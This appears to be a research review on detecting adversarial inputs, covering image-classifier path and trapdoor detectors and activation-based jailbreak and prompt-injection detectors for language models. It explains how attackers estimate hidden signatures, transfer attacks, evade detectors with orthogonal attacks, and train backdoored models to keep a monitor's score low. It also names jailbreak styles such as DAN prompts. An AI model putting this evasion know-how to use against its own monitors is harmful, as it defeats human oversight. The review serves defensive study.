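Hiding the final classifier adds little protection, because an attacker who has the rest of the system can run a few hundred benign images through the network and see which scores are typical.

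### Rebuilding the class paths

Computing a class path involves no randomness, so anyone with the same weights, rule and training images will get the same path. If an operator uses a published network trained on a public dataset such as ImageNet, hiding the class paths protects very little.

If the training images are private, an attacker could collect similar ones. Gan and colleagues found that class paths begin to level off at around 100 images, which suggests that about that many per class might give a fair approximation. However, they measured this with their own training images and did not test whether an outsider's images would produce similar paths.

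The errors an attacker is likely to make in estimating a class path would do the attack little harm. Suppose the operator builds the path from 1,000 images and the attacker from 100 others of the same kind. A neuron that is important for one image in 100 will almost certainly be in the operator's path, but the attacker's version will lack it 37% of the time. This only leaves the attacker with fewer neurons to use. The harmful error is to include a neuron that is not in the operator's path, and the chance of this is at most about 3.5% for any given neuron, however often it is important. Such errors could still add up if a great many neurons were important only very rarely, but then class paths would not stop growing so early as images are added. The risk is greater if the attacker's images differ systematically from the operator's, for example because they come from a different kind of camera.

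The closest experiment is by Carlini and Wagner, on the detector that compares an image's last hidden layer with those of training images that have the predicted label. They gave the defender 95% of the training images of handwritten digits and the attacker the other 5%, roughly 300 images of each digit. The attacker built a separate detector from these images and designed the attack against it. The altered images also evaded the real detector, and needed no more change than when the attacker had full knowledge. This supports the inference about class paths, but that detector measures closeness to a set of examples, and this measure probably depends less on the exact examples than a list of individual neurons does.

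### Attacking through a substitute model

An attacker without the weights can train a substitute model, design adversarial examples against it and try them on the original. This often works because adversarial examples tend to transfer, meaning an image that fools one network also fools another trained for the same task. Carlini and Wagner used transfer to test attackers with limited knowledge. In most of these tests, they split the training data in half, built one system on each half, and gave the attacker full access to only one.

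| Detector | What the attacker lacked | Successful attacks | Average change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Classifier and detector | 98% | 5.3 (5.1 with no detector) |
| Small network that reads inner layers | Detector | 84% | – |
| The same, with high-confidence attacks | Detector | 98% | 28% larger |
| Varying predictions when neurons are switched off at random | Classifier and detector | 90% | 3.68 |
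| The same, with a stronger attack | Classifier and detector | 98% | 4.23 |

A high-confidence attack pushes the image well past the point where the label changes, which leaves a margin for differences between the two systems. All these results are for handwritten digits, but Carlini and Wagner describe the detector that reads inner layers as designed for CIFAR-10, so the dataset named for that detector's result may be a mistake.

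In the results for the extra class, an attacker with the weights needed an average change of 2.05 to fool the classifier alone, and 2.26 to evade the detector as well. Without the weights, the attacker needed 5.1 and 5.3. Hiding the weights therefore more than doubled the required change, while the detector added only about 0.2 in either case.

Transfer is less certain to work against a path detector. Two networks trained separately can do the same job with differently arranged neurons, so the substitute's class paths would not reveal which neurons matter in the original. The attack would work only if an image that fits the right class path in the substitute also fits it in the original, and none of the experiments above tests whether this happens. An operator who keeps the weights private probably gains much more than one who hides only the class paths.

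### Visible decisions and physical signals

If a service visibly rejects the images that its detector flags, an attacker can learn from the rejections. Each decision provides at most one bit, and VGG-16 has about 13 million neurons, so reconstructing a class path from scratch would take an enormous number of decisions. But an attacker doesn't need the whole class path. A few decisions could show whether a rebuilt profile is accurate enough, and the attacker may want only one accepted image.

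The detector's running time could also reveal something about the extraction rule. Backward extraction takes much longer when θ is higher, so an attacker who knew the type of hardware and could time the detector's answers might be able to estimate θ.

An attacker who owns the device, such as a camera with a built-in classifier, could measure its power consumption too. Paul and Zuzak found that power measurements are noisy, but the owner can run the same image as often as necessary and average the readings. These are reasons to expect some leakage, but there seems to be no published attempt to recover a class path this way.

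### Secrecy and random choices

Designers of security systems usually assume that attackers will learn the method, so they rely on a short secret that is easy to replace, such as a password or an encryption key. A class path makes a poor secret because an attacker can compute it from other information, and the operator can replace it only by changing the extraction rule or retraining the network.

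Hiding the profile also doesn't help if the detector misses attacks that weren't designed to evade it. One such detector is AmI, which was built for face-recognition networks. It uses interpretability techniques to identify important neurons, makes a copy of the network in which those neurons have more influence, and rejects an image if the original and the copy classify it differently. *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) found AmI completely ineffective, even against attacks that took no account of it. AmI doesn't use class paths, so its failure is little evidence about Ptolemy, but it shows that a detector based on important neurons can fail.

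An operator could instead prepare several extraction rules and choose one at random for each image. The choice is limited because some rules are much worse at detecting attacks than others, and each rule needs its own class paths.

Choosing the layers at random makes evasion harder. When a detector pools all the layers, an attacker can offset a poor fit in a small layer with a good fit in a large one. This is risky if the layers are chosen at random, because the detector may read the small layer without the large one. But if every layer has a similarity of at least 0.9, so does every possible selection of layers, and the attacker can aim for this without knowing which layers the detector will read.

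The same reasoning applies to the detector that switches neurons off at random. Carlini and Wagner beat it by searching for images that fooled several fixed versions of the network at once. It was the only one of the ten detectors they tested that they did not consider completely broken, and they called randomisation the most promising direction for future work. On CIFAR-10, the detector increased the change an attacker needed about fivefold, to 1.1, but the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

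A fivefold increase makes the attack harder, but whether that protects anything depends on the attacker's limits. It could stop someone who has to keep the change extremely small or who needs thousands of images quickly, but it does not stop an attacker whose only constraint is that people shouldn't notice the change.

### Trapdoors

A defender can also plant a weakness for attackers to find. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) train networks with such weaknesses, called trapdoors or honeypots. A trapdoor is a small pattern, such as a faint 6-by-6-pixel square in the corner of the picture. During training, the network learns to output "gibbon" for any picture that carries the gibbon trapdoor, which creates a shortcut to that label. An attacker who searches for a small change that produces "gibbon" will probably find one that affects the network in the same way as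 the trapdoor, even if the two look nothing alike.

The defender runs many pictures that carry the pattern through the network and averages their activations just before the final layer. This average, φ, is the trapdoor's signature. For a new image with activations h, the detector computes the cosine similarity

cos(h, φ) = h·φ / (‖h‖·‖φ‖),

which measures how far the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, regardless of their size. With only two neurons and a signature of (3, 4), an image with activations of (6, 8) scores 1, and one with (5, 0) scores 0.6. The detector flags images that score above a threshold, which the defender sets using benign images.

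A trapdoor detector works the opposite way from a path detector: its signature describes attacks, so it raises an alarm when an image matches. An attacker only has to avoid resembling that signature, whereas evading a path detector requires resembling normal images of the right class.

Shan and colleagues prove that an adversarial example whose activations are close enough to those of pictures with the trapdoor will fool the network with probability at least 1 − μ, where μ is how often the trapdoor itself fails. If the attacker's images come from a different source, the minimum probability falls to 1 − μ − ρ, where ρ measures the difference between the sources. With μ at 0.03 and ρ at 0.1, the attack would succeed at least 87% of the time. They prove that following the trapdoor is enough for an attack to succeed but, as they acknowledge, not that every successful attack follows it. The defence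 therefore depends on whether attacks follow the trapdoor in practice.

Shan and colleagues tested the trapdoor detector against six ordinary attacks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 objects and the faces of 1,283 people. Each network had a trapdoor for every class. The detector caught at least 94% of the adversarial inputs from each attack at a false positive rate of 5%, and at least 88.3% at a rate of 2%. The trapdoors lowered the networks' accuracy on normal images by at most 1.04% and lengthened training by at most half.

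The trapdoor defense also resisted attacks designed on another model. When an attacker trained a substitute on the traffic-sign network's answers, the substitute inherited the trapdoor, and the detector still caught over 95% of the attacks designed on it. An attacker who knew the exact pattern could retrain a copy of the network to remove the trapdoor. For traffic signs, the detector caught only about 7% of the attacks designed on this cleaned copy, but hardly any of them fooled the original network. Across three of the tasks, at most 6.7% of such attacks did. Attacks designed on a network trained without any trapdoor fooled the protected one at most 3% of the time, compared with 98% transfer in Carlini and Wagner's tests. Trapdoors may change a network enough to disrupt transfer, but an attacker willing to make larger changes to the inputs might have done better.

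### Finding the signature

The defence failed against attacks aimed directly at the signature. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) first used the usual weighted sum of two goals, fooling the classifier and lowering the cosine similarity to the signature, while changing no pixel by more than 8 levels out of 255. The detector's AUC fell from at least 0.97 for earlier attacks to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The defence's inventors had tried the same formula without success. Carlini could not explain the difference, but he found that a weight of 8 worked, while 5 was too small and 10 was too large.

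A version of the attack that worked on one goal at a time, an early form of the orthogonal method, reduced the detector's AUC to 0.02. At a 10% false positive rate, the detector caught none of the attacks. Carlini completed the final break two and a half hours after first looking at the code.

Hiding the signature did not help either. The defence works because ordinary attacks produce activations close to the signature, so an attacker can estimate it by averaging the activations of ordinary adversarial examples. Carlini reports that the same attack succeeds with this estimate in place of the real signature. The attacker needs the network's weights but no information from the defender about the trapdoor.

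Path detectors have a similar weakness. An attacker can collect benign images and take the union of their paths to approximate the secret class path, much as they can generate attacks and average them to approximate the secret in a trapdoor defence. The rebuilt class path has not had the same test, but either detector can work only if its secret describes inputs in general, including those an outsider can obtain.

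Carlini argues more generally that a detector cannot catch more than half of the attacks if the attacker can make two adversarial examples from the same picture whose activations are perpendicular, and submits one of them at random. This holds if the detector's threshold is a cosine similarity above 0.71, or if the signature lies close to one of the two directions. A signature halfway between two perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both, so a detector with a lower threshold would catch both examples.

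### Comparing a random sample of neurons

Shan and colleagues responded by comparing only a random sample of neurons, which the defender can change with almost no effort. They had found that about 900 neurons chosen at random from the later layers of the traffic-sign network could catch over 96% of ordinary attacks. An attacker might lower the overall cosine similarity by greatly changing the activations of some neurons, but a sample that leaves out those neurons could still match the signature.

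They tested this on handwritten digits against two attacks developed with Carlini, one in which the attacker knows the signature and one in which the attacker estimates it. Without sampling, nearly 90% of the attacks with the known signature succeeded. When the detector used a random 5% of the neurons, about 40% did. Planting several trapdoors per class made little further difference to this attack, but combined with sampling, it reduced the success rate with an estimated signature to below 40%. Each figure comes from ten attacks on each of five networks, so the margin of error on 40% is at least 14 percentage points either way. Shan and colleagues call the results preliminary and say that stronger attacks need study.

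Bryniarski and colleagues later attacked a version of the detector with random neurons on CIFAR-10. A simple attack failed, and the detector had an AUC of 0.994 against the fast gradient sign method. Their orthogonal method succeeded every time at a false positive rate of 5%, without changing any pixel by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original evaluation had reported a success rate of 2%. At a false positive rate of 50%, their text gives a success rate above 99.9%, but their table gives 92 to 93%. The detector is useless against this attack by either figure. Its inventors confirmed that the images evaded it.

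The attack by Bryniarski and colleagues may not settle whether a constantly changing sample of neurons would work. As they describe the defence, the detector ignores the same neurons it left out when it created the signature, and their attacker had direct access to the detector. If the sample was fixed, the attacker could optimise against it. Shan and colleagues had proposed switching between samples unpredictably, which would force the attacker to find an image that passes with most samples. Carlini and Wagner's successful attack on a defence that randomly switches neurons off suggests that this is possible, though it might take a larger change to the image.

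Sampling would probably help Ptolemy less. If 90% of an image's important neurons are inside the class path, about 90% of a random sample of them will be too, so on average the score doesn't move towards detection. Sampling also makes scores noisier, including those of benign images, so the operator would have to lower the threshold or accept more false alarms.

### Limits on repeated attempts

Random choices protect much less if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 40% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78% after three and 92% after five. An operator who uses randomisation therefore needs to limit attempts, for example by blocking an account after several rejections.

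A limit on rejections per account can't be too strict, because the detector also rejects some ordinary images. With a false positive rate of 5%, a user who submits 20 ordinary images has a 64% chance of at least one rejection, so blocking accounts after a single rejection would soon exclude most legitimate users. If the limit is five rejections, an attacker with a 40% success rate will usually get an image through before reaching it, and can open another account if not.

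A query limit works best against an attacker who needs the service's answers to guide the search. It does little against one who has the weights and has rebuilt the class paths, because that attacker can test any number of images privately and submit only one that passes.

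## Do malicious prompts take distinct paths through language models?

Malicious prompts often produce different activations from benign ones, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from malice. Detectors that read activations can separate the two groups well on familiar kinds of prompt, but they do worse on prompts from a new source, and some react more to strange wording than to harmful requests. Most of the evidence is about whole layers, so it is only loosely comparable with the evidence on important neurons in image classifiers.

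### What can stand for a path

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer adjusts the hidden states in two stages. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network, made of neurons like those in an image classifier, processes each token separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state.

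In a language model, the closest equivalent of an activation path is the set of feed-forward neurons that contribute most to the output. A rule for extracting the path would have to account for the length of the prompt, because a neuron has a separate activation for each token. For example, the rule would have to specify whether the path includes a neuron that matters for only one token in 500.

Mixture-of-experts models have a more natural path, which can be defined without setting a threshold for what counts. The router picks a few experts for each token and the others do not run, so the list of chosen experts resembles the list of blocks that a conventional program executes.

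Researchers can also follow the hidden state from layer to layer. This shows how the model's representation of the prompt changes, but not which neurons or experts changed it. Different neurons can produce the same change, so two prompts with similar hidden states at every layer could still have different activation paths.

Of five studies from 2026, one tracks individual experts. The other four mainly summarize whole layers. Two of those follow the hidden state through the network, and two train classifiers on one layer at a time. Unlike the image detectors, none of these studies traces which neurons contributed to the output.

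### Do harmful prompts use different experts?

Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, recorded which experts Mixtral 8x7B used for ten benign and ten harmful prompts. Mixtral has 32 layers with eight experts each, or 256 layer-expert pairs, and its router picks two experts per layer for each token. Siddiky calculated each expert's share of the router's choices in its layer, then counted the fewest pairs needed to cover 80% of the total. The average was 151.1 pairs for benign prompts and 154.3 for harmful ones.

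Harmful prompts therefore spread their tokens over almost as many experts as benign prompts do, but these figures don't show that the experts are the same. If benign prompts used only the first four experts in every layer and harmful prompts only the last four, both groups would need the same number of pairs but share none.

A direct comparison of benign and harmful prompts found limited differences. For 216 of the 256 pairs, the average shares in the two groups were within five percentage points of each other. Among the rest, 22 had higher shares for benign prompts and 18 for harmful prompts. Five points is a wide margin when the average share is 12.5%, since an expert whose share rose from 10% to 14% would still count as shared. The ten most-used pairs in each group had only three in common, although two random sets of ten would usually share none.

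With ten prompts in each group, some of these differences could easily come from the particular subjects and phrasing. Shuffling the "benign" and "harmful" labels and counting how many pairs still differ by five points would be one way to check. Siddiky reports that Mixtral's developers found routing follows syntax more than subject matter, which is another reason to suspect phrasing.

Siddiky also measured how strongly the router's weights for each expert affected the model's prediction error. By this measure, eight of the top ten pairs were the same for harmful and harmless prompts. The routing choices that most affect the model's predictions therefore seem to involve largely the same experts for both.

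The results also suggest that a stored profile like Ptolemy's would not work for Mixtral's experts. Covering 95% of the routing for an average prompt took about 210 of the 256 pairs. A profile combining the pairs used by many prompts would soon include nearly all of them, so any new prompt would fit it.

Attackers have also compared activations on benign and malicious prompts, to find safety-related components and weaken them.

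### Measuring unusual changes between layers

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) presents LCF, a detector that follows the hidden state of the prompt's last token. LCF assumes that this state changes smoothly from layer to layer for ordinary prompts and jumps in unusual ways for malicious ones. It needs 200 clean prompts for calibration but no examples of attacks.

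LCF first computes the change between neighboring layers, δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ, where hₗ is the hidden state at layer l. It then scores how unusual the change is:

sₗ = ‖(δₗ − μₗ) / σₗ‖.

μₗ and σₗ are the mean and standard deviation of each number in δₗ over the clean prompts, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to numbers that usually vary little. A shift of 0.1 is ten standard deviations if a number normally varies by 0.01, but only a tenth of one if it normally varies by 1.

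LCF rescales these scores so that every layer has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the clean prompts. It then combines the list of rescaled scores, z, into one number:

D = √(zᵀPz).

The matrix P is the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, which describes how the layers' scores rise and fall together on clean prompts. Suppose two layers' scores have a correlation of 0.8. If both are two standard deviations above average, D is 2.1. If one is two above and the other two below, D is 6.3, because clean prompts rarely produce that combination. Two hundred prompts are few for estimating a covariance matrix over 28 to 48 layers, so Min and colleagues stabilize the estimate with a standard correction, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.

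D can also be high when a prompt is too close to the average. With 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, sₗ is typically about 64. A prompt whose changes matched the clean average exactly would have an sₗ of 0, far below that of any real prompt. LCF should therefore flag an attack that copies averages, like the one Hosseini and colleagues used against a detector based on logits.

LCF flags a prompt if D exceeds a threshold intended to reject 10% of clean prompts. The check runs before the model writes its first token and adds less than 0.1% to the running time, because the model computes the hidden states anyway.

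Min and colleagues tested LCF on three kinds of jailbreaks, malicious prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training. In DAN prompts, the attacker tells the model to act as an AI without restrictions. In softer role-play prompts, the attacker presents the request as a creative exercise. GCG prompts end in gibberish chosen by an optimization program. The researchers also tested LCF on harmful requests with no jailbreak wording.

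| Prompts flagged by LCF | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Softer role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Plain harmful requests | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Clean prompts (false alarms) | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

The detection rates for DAN are high, but so are the false positive rates. A service that refused every flagged prompt would turn away at least 1,300 of every 10,000 ordinary requests. The DAN and role-play tests also used only 50 prompts each.

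### Ranking the nearest reference prompts

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces MTK, a detector that compares each prompt with stored examples instead of an average. MTK stores the hidden states of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts at every layer. The malicious references are plain harmful requests, so MTK needs no examples of jailbreaks.

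For a new prompt, MTK ranks all 1,600 references at each layer by how close their hidden states are to the prompt's. If the two nearest references are malicious and the third is benign, the nearest benign reference has rank 3. MTK averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign references to reduce the effect of any one unusual reference. The lowest possible average is 5.5, when the ten nearest references are all benign. If 30 malicious references are closer than all ten, the average is 35.5.

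A model with 32 layers thus reduces each prompt to a list of 32 average ranks. MTK passes this list to an isolation forest trained only on benign prompts. The forest repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a list as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest.

Zhang and colleagues expect a jailbreak to resemble malicious references in some layers and then move towards benign ones in later layers, because the added wording counteracts the features that would cause a refusal. They illustrate this pattern with one kind of jailbreak. But the isolation forest flags any unusual list of ranks, including one that is high throughout, so MTK's accuracy does not confirm their explanation.

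Across ten kinds of jailbreak, MTK's average AUC was between 0.92 and 0.95 on each of four models. It had the highest AUC of eight detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. In a separate test on Llama 2, it caught 95% of GCG attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. This may be a favorable case, because MTK's AUC for GCG on the same model was 0.929 in the larger comparison, which used other benign prompts. A detector with that AUC would normally catch fewer than 95% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate.

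The two detectors differ on where jailbreaks stand out. With LCF, DAN and GCG prompts deviated most in the first six layers, whereas MTK worked better with the later half of the layers than with the earlier half. Both results may be right, since the models and measures differ, but together they don't identify a single stage of processing where jailbreaks deviate from normal prompts.

### Intent, topic, wording or unfamiliarity?

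Suppose a detector flags a prompt that tells the model to play an AI without rules and then asks for a poison recipe. The detector may be responding to the harmful intent, the topic of poison, the role-play wording, or how much the prompt differs from those in its calibration set. Separating these explanations requires prompts that vary one factor at a time.

Min and colleagues' plain harmful requests have harmful content but no jailbreak wording. On Llama-3-8B, LCF detected 92% of DAN prompts but only 27% of plain requests, which is about twice its false positive rate, so on this model it mostly detects wording. On Qwen2.5-14B, LCF flagged 92% of the plain requests, so it did not need jailbreak wording to detect them. It may have been responding to their subject matter rather than their intent, because harmful requests also tend to concern different subjects from the clean prompts.

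The smaller models' activations contain information that LCF fails to use. Another detector, LLMScan, had an AUC of at least 0.98 on the plain requests for all four models. LLMScan skips layers or replaces tokens and measures how the model's computation changes, which took 5 to 25 seconds per prompt in Min and colleagues' tests. Because it trains on labeled attacks, it could have learned to recognize topics too.

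Harmless requests about dangerous-sounding subjects help show whether a detector responds to topic or intent. Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on such prompts from a collection called OR-Bench, and it flagged only 2% of them, compared with 5% of ordinary prompts. This is the best evidence among these studies that a detector can avoid flagging prompts just because they contain alarming words. However, 200 of MTK's 800 benign references also came from OR-Bench, so the lower rate may partly reflect the collection's style.

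Access to such examples is probably not the whole explanation. When Zhang and colleagues added them to the training data of seven other detectors, false alarms on OR-Bench fell, but several of the detectors caught fewer attacks. One detector, SelfDefend, still flagged 26% of the harmless prompts, down from 55%. Testing MTK on sensitive but harmless prompts from a different collection would show how much it depends on familiar examples.

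Models without safety training provide a different kind of control. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) compared benign and jailbreak prompts in eight models. Three were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, and a fourth had its safety training deliberately undone.

For each layer, they arranged the activations in a three-dimensional table X, indexed by prompt, token position and position in the hidden state. They approximated it as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

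X ≈ Σ aᵣ ∘ bᵣ ∘ cᵣ, for r from 1 to 20.

The symbol ∘ means multiplying every combination of entries, one from each of the three lists. The list aᵣ gives the strength of pattern r in each prompt, while bᵣ and cᵣ describe where the pattern appears among the tokens and within the hidden state. Each prompt thus becomes 20 numbers per layer, which a simple classifier uses to decide whether the prompt is a jailbreak.

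The classifiers separated the two groups well in all eight models, often from the early layers on. Safety training can't be the source of the signal in the base models, which had none. The prompts' wording is a more likely source, especially as most of the jailbreaks told the model to adopt a persona or ignore its rules. A text-only classifier might do just as well, and comparing the two would show what the activations add.

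Kadali and Papalexakis also tried skipping layers whose activations looked like those from a jailbreak. In the model without working safety training, this stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 benign prompts intact. They counted garbled output as a successful defense, so the result does not show that the skipped layers handle jailbreaks in particular. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen layers on the same jailbreaks would be a useful comparison.

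The clearest evidence for unfamiliarity comes from Min and colleagues' prompt injection tests. They planted text in emails and in material for questions about code, then compared each altered prompt with its original. When the planted text was malicious code, LCF flagged all of it in emails, where code is out of place. In questions about code, LCF flagged all of it on Qwen2.5-14B but only 43% on Llama-3-8B.

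LCF flagged every planted instruction to do a different, harmless task, on every model, so it must be detecting something other than harmful content. An operator may still want these inputs flagged, since an email should not be giving the model instructions. LCF also needs clean examples from the setting where it is used. Min and colleagues found that calibration on general instructions does not carry over to emails or questions about code.

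A fuller experiment would use harmful and harmless requests on the same subject, each in both plain and jailbreak wording. One of the four groups would be harmless requests in jailbreak wording, such as a role-play prompt that asks how to store household chemicals safely. If a detector flagged these as often as real jailbreaks, it would be responding to the wording.

Even a perfect detector of this type could only detect intent that is evident in the text, because the same conversation produces the same activations whoever types it.

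### Prompts from a new source

A classifier trained on labeled prompts can learn where they came from. If all the emails in its training data are benign, it can label them correctly by recognizing that they are emails, without learning anything about attacks. A test on more emails from the same collection would not reveal the problem.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested for this with about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and benign text. The main classifiers estimated the probability that a prompt was malicious from a weighted sum of the numbers in one token's hidden state at a single layer. In the usual test, prompts from every dataset appear in both the training and the test data. Fomin compared this with training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out. Each dataset was left out in turn, with two similar datasets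 counted as one, which made 17 rounds.

| Model | AUC, all datasets in training | AUC, test dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

In the usual test, the classifier looks almost perfect for every model. On unfamiliar datasets, its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random malicious prompt above a random benign one) falls from 0.996 to about 0.91 for Llama and from 0.998 to 0.83 for the smallest Qwen model. These AUCs are far above 0.5, so the classifiers learn something that carries over to new datasets, though it could be topic or wording.

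Results on individual datasets are more worrying for an operator. On benign emails from Enron, the Llama classifier's false positive rate was 0.8% when it had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it had not. It caught 91% of harmful requests in one unfamiliar dataset, AdvBench, but only 43% in another, HarmBench. The detection rate on InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections aimed at models that use software tools, was 99% with Llama and 0% with the smallest Qwen model.

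A classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset from Llama's activations 89% of the time. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so knowing the source reveals whether a prompt from one of them is malicious. But the drop in accuracy also occurs in datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, averaging 12.5 percentage points across five datasets.

Fomin does not claim that recognizing datasets causes the drop. A separate program had extracted features from the activations, and Fomin identified 14 whose usefulness depended on particular datasets. Removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points. In another experiment, removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Information about the source therefore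 seems to overlap with information about attacks, which makes it hard to discard one and keep the other.

Part of the drop may have other causes. Leaving out a dataset can remove the only examples of a certain type of attack, which makes the test harder for any classifier. The AUC also pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. If some give generally higher scores than others, the pooled AUC falls even when each one ranks its own prompts well. An operator would face a similar problem, however, because a threshold that suits familiar prompts may not suit new ones.

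LCF and MTK do not train on labeled jailbreaks, so they can't learn that a particular dataset consists of attacks. They do depend on which benign prompts they are given, although MTK did well on benign prompts from ToxicChat, which was not among its references. When Zhang and colleagues drew MTK's benign references from one dataset and its malicious references from another, its average AUC on Llama 2 across different pairs of datasets was 0.88, which is still useful but lower than with the default mixture.

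Reading activations can still be worthwhile. Fomin compared the Llama classifier, tested only on unfamiliar datasets, with LlamaGuard, a filter that uses only the text. The classifier caught 53% of prompt injections hidden in outside material and LlamaGuard caught 27%, with false positive rates of 3.7% and 3.0% respectively. LlamaGuard did much better on plain harmful requests, catching 97% while the classifier caught 65%.

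### Attackers who take the detector into account

Zhang and colleagues also tested detectors against jailbreaks designed to evade them. Four earlier detectors, most of which read hidden states at one or a few layers, caught almost none of these attacks on Vicuna and between 0% and 28% on Llama 2. MTK caught 85% on Vicuna and 76% on Llama 2.

This comparison favors MTK, because its ranks change in steps and have no gradient. Attacks on it had to substitute distances to the reference prompts, much as Ptolemy's adaptive test used activations instead of path similarity. Two of the three substitutes pulled the prompt towards all the benign references, although MTK uses only the ten nearest. MTK's result may therefore depend as much on the substitutes as on the detector.

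Zhang and colleagues estimate that at most 19% of the attacks on Llama 2 both jailbroke the model and escaped detection by MTK. They multiply the share of attacks that succeeded by the share that escaped. If both shares refer to all attempts, this is correct only when success and escape are unrelated. With one setting, 38% of attacks succeeded and 48% escaped, so the product is 18%. If all the successful attacks were among those that escaped, the figure would be 38%.

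Min and colleagues tested LCF against an informed attacker who used backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that someone plants during training and later sets off with a trigger in the prompt. The attacker trained the model to keep D low whenever the trigger appeared. At the strongest setting, LCF missed 76.5% of the triggered prompts for one type of backdoor, but only 16.5% and 4% for two others. A version that read only one layer missed at least 90% for all three, which supports reading every layer.

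A jailbreak writer can change only the prompt, and so has less control over the hidden states than someone who trains the model. That should make LCF harder to evade, but Min and colleagues leave evasive jailbreaks to future work. LCF's detection rates for jailbreaks therefore come only from prompts not designed to evade it.

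## What test would show that a path detector withstands an informed attacker?

In a convincing test, people other than the designers would attack the detector with full knowledge of how it works. They would count an attack as successful only if the same altered image fooled the classifier and evaded the detector. No path detector seems to have faced such a test. The closest substitute is an adaptive attack by the detector's own designers, and experience with other defences suggests that this is weak evidence.

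### Why the designers' own attack is weak evidence

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. They estimate that almost no new defences came with an adaptive test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Most of the thirteen had an adaptive test, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all of them with well-known techniques. The developers of twelve of the defences confirmed the results.

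In most cases, the model's accuracy under attack fell close to zero. In others the drop was smaller. One classifier fell from 57% to 43.9%, about what the same model achieved without the defence. The thirteen defences included no path detectors and were not a random sample, though Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they had originally selected. If we treat the thirteen as a random sample, breaking all of them implies with 95% confidence that at least 79% of similar defences would fail.

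Some of the original tests stopped their attacks too early. In the test of one defence, a group of networks trained to disagree with one another, the attacks ran for only ten steps and the reported accuracy was 48%. Tripling the step size cut this to 26%, running 250 steps cut it to 10%, trying three times per image cut it to 7%, and adding a different attack cut it to zero.

Other designers tested their defences with an old attack they hadn't adapted. For example, one defence blends the input with other randomly chosen images and averages the network's predictions. Its designers tested it by averaging the results of several ordinary attacks, which did not account for the blending.

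Designers also make the attacker's task too hard when they test their defences. One defence has a detector for each class but uses only the one for the predicted class. Its designers tried to fool all the detectors at once. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time, fooled only that class's detector and kept the best result, which lowered accuracy from 30% to 11%. Ptolemy's adaptive test was similarly too demanding because the attack tried to reproduce every activation.

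Complicated loss functions also weakened some attacks. One detector checks that an image keeps its label when noise is added and that it lies close to a point where the label would change. Its designers attacked it with a weighted sum of four terms, two of which had no usable gradient. Tramèr and colleagues instead made adversarial examples that the model classified with very high confidence, then moved each one back towards the original image until it had both properties. Accuracy fell below 1%, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial examples.

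They also warn against inconsistent losses, where a better value doesn't mean a better attack. Ptolemy's test has this problem. Suppose neurons A, B and C each have a connecting weight of 1, and a neuron counts as important if its partial sum is above 0.2. Only A is in the gibbon class path. In the gibbon photograph that the attacker is copying, the three activations are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. An altered panda image with activations of 0.5, 0.22 and 0.22 has a squared mismatch of only 0.029, but B and C are now important, so its path similarity is 1/3. Another with activations of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 has a larger mismatch, 0.16, but a path similarity of 1, so minimizing the loss favors the first image, which the detector would catch.

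Gan and colleagues defended their choice of loss partly by arguing that a strict requirement on the path leaves no gradient to follow. One of the thirteen defences relied on the same difficulty. Each layer of its network keeps only the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch neurons on or off. At each step, Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smooth slope by averaging the effects of 20,000 small changes to the image. After 100 steps, accuracy had fallen from 50% to 0.16%. This requires running the network two million times per image, which is a lot of computation but feasible, and the same method could work on path similarity.

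### From detecting attacks to classifying them

It is also possible to check whether a test result is implausibly good without attacking the detector. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2.

A system is robust on a given image if it accepts the unaltered version and labels it correctly, and if, for every altered version within ε, it either gives the correct label or raises an alarm.

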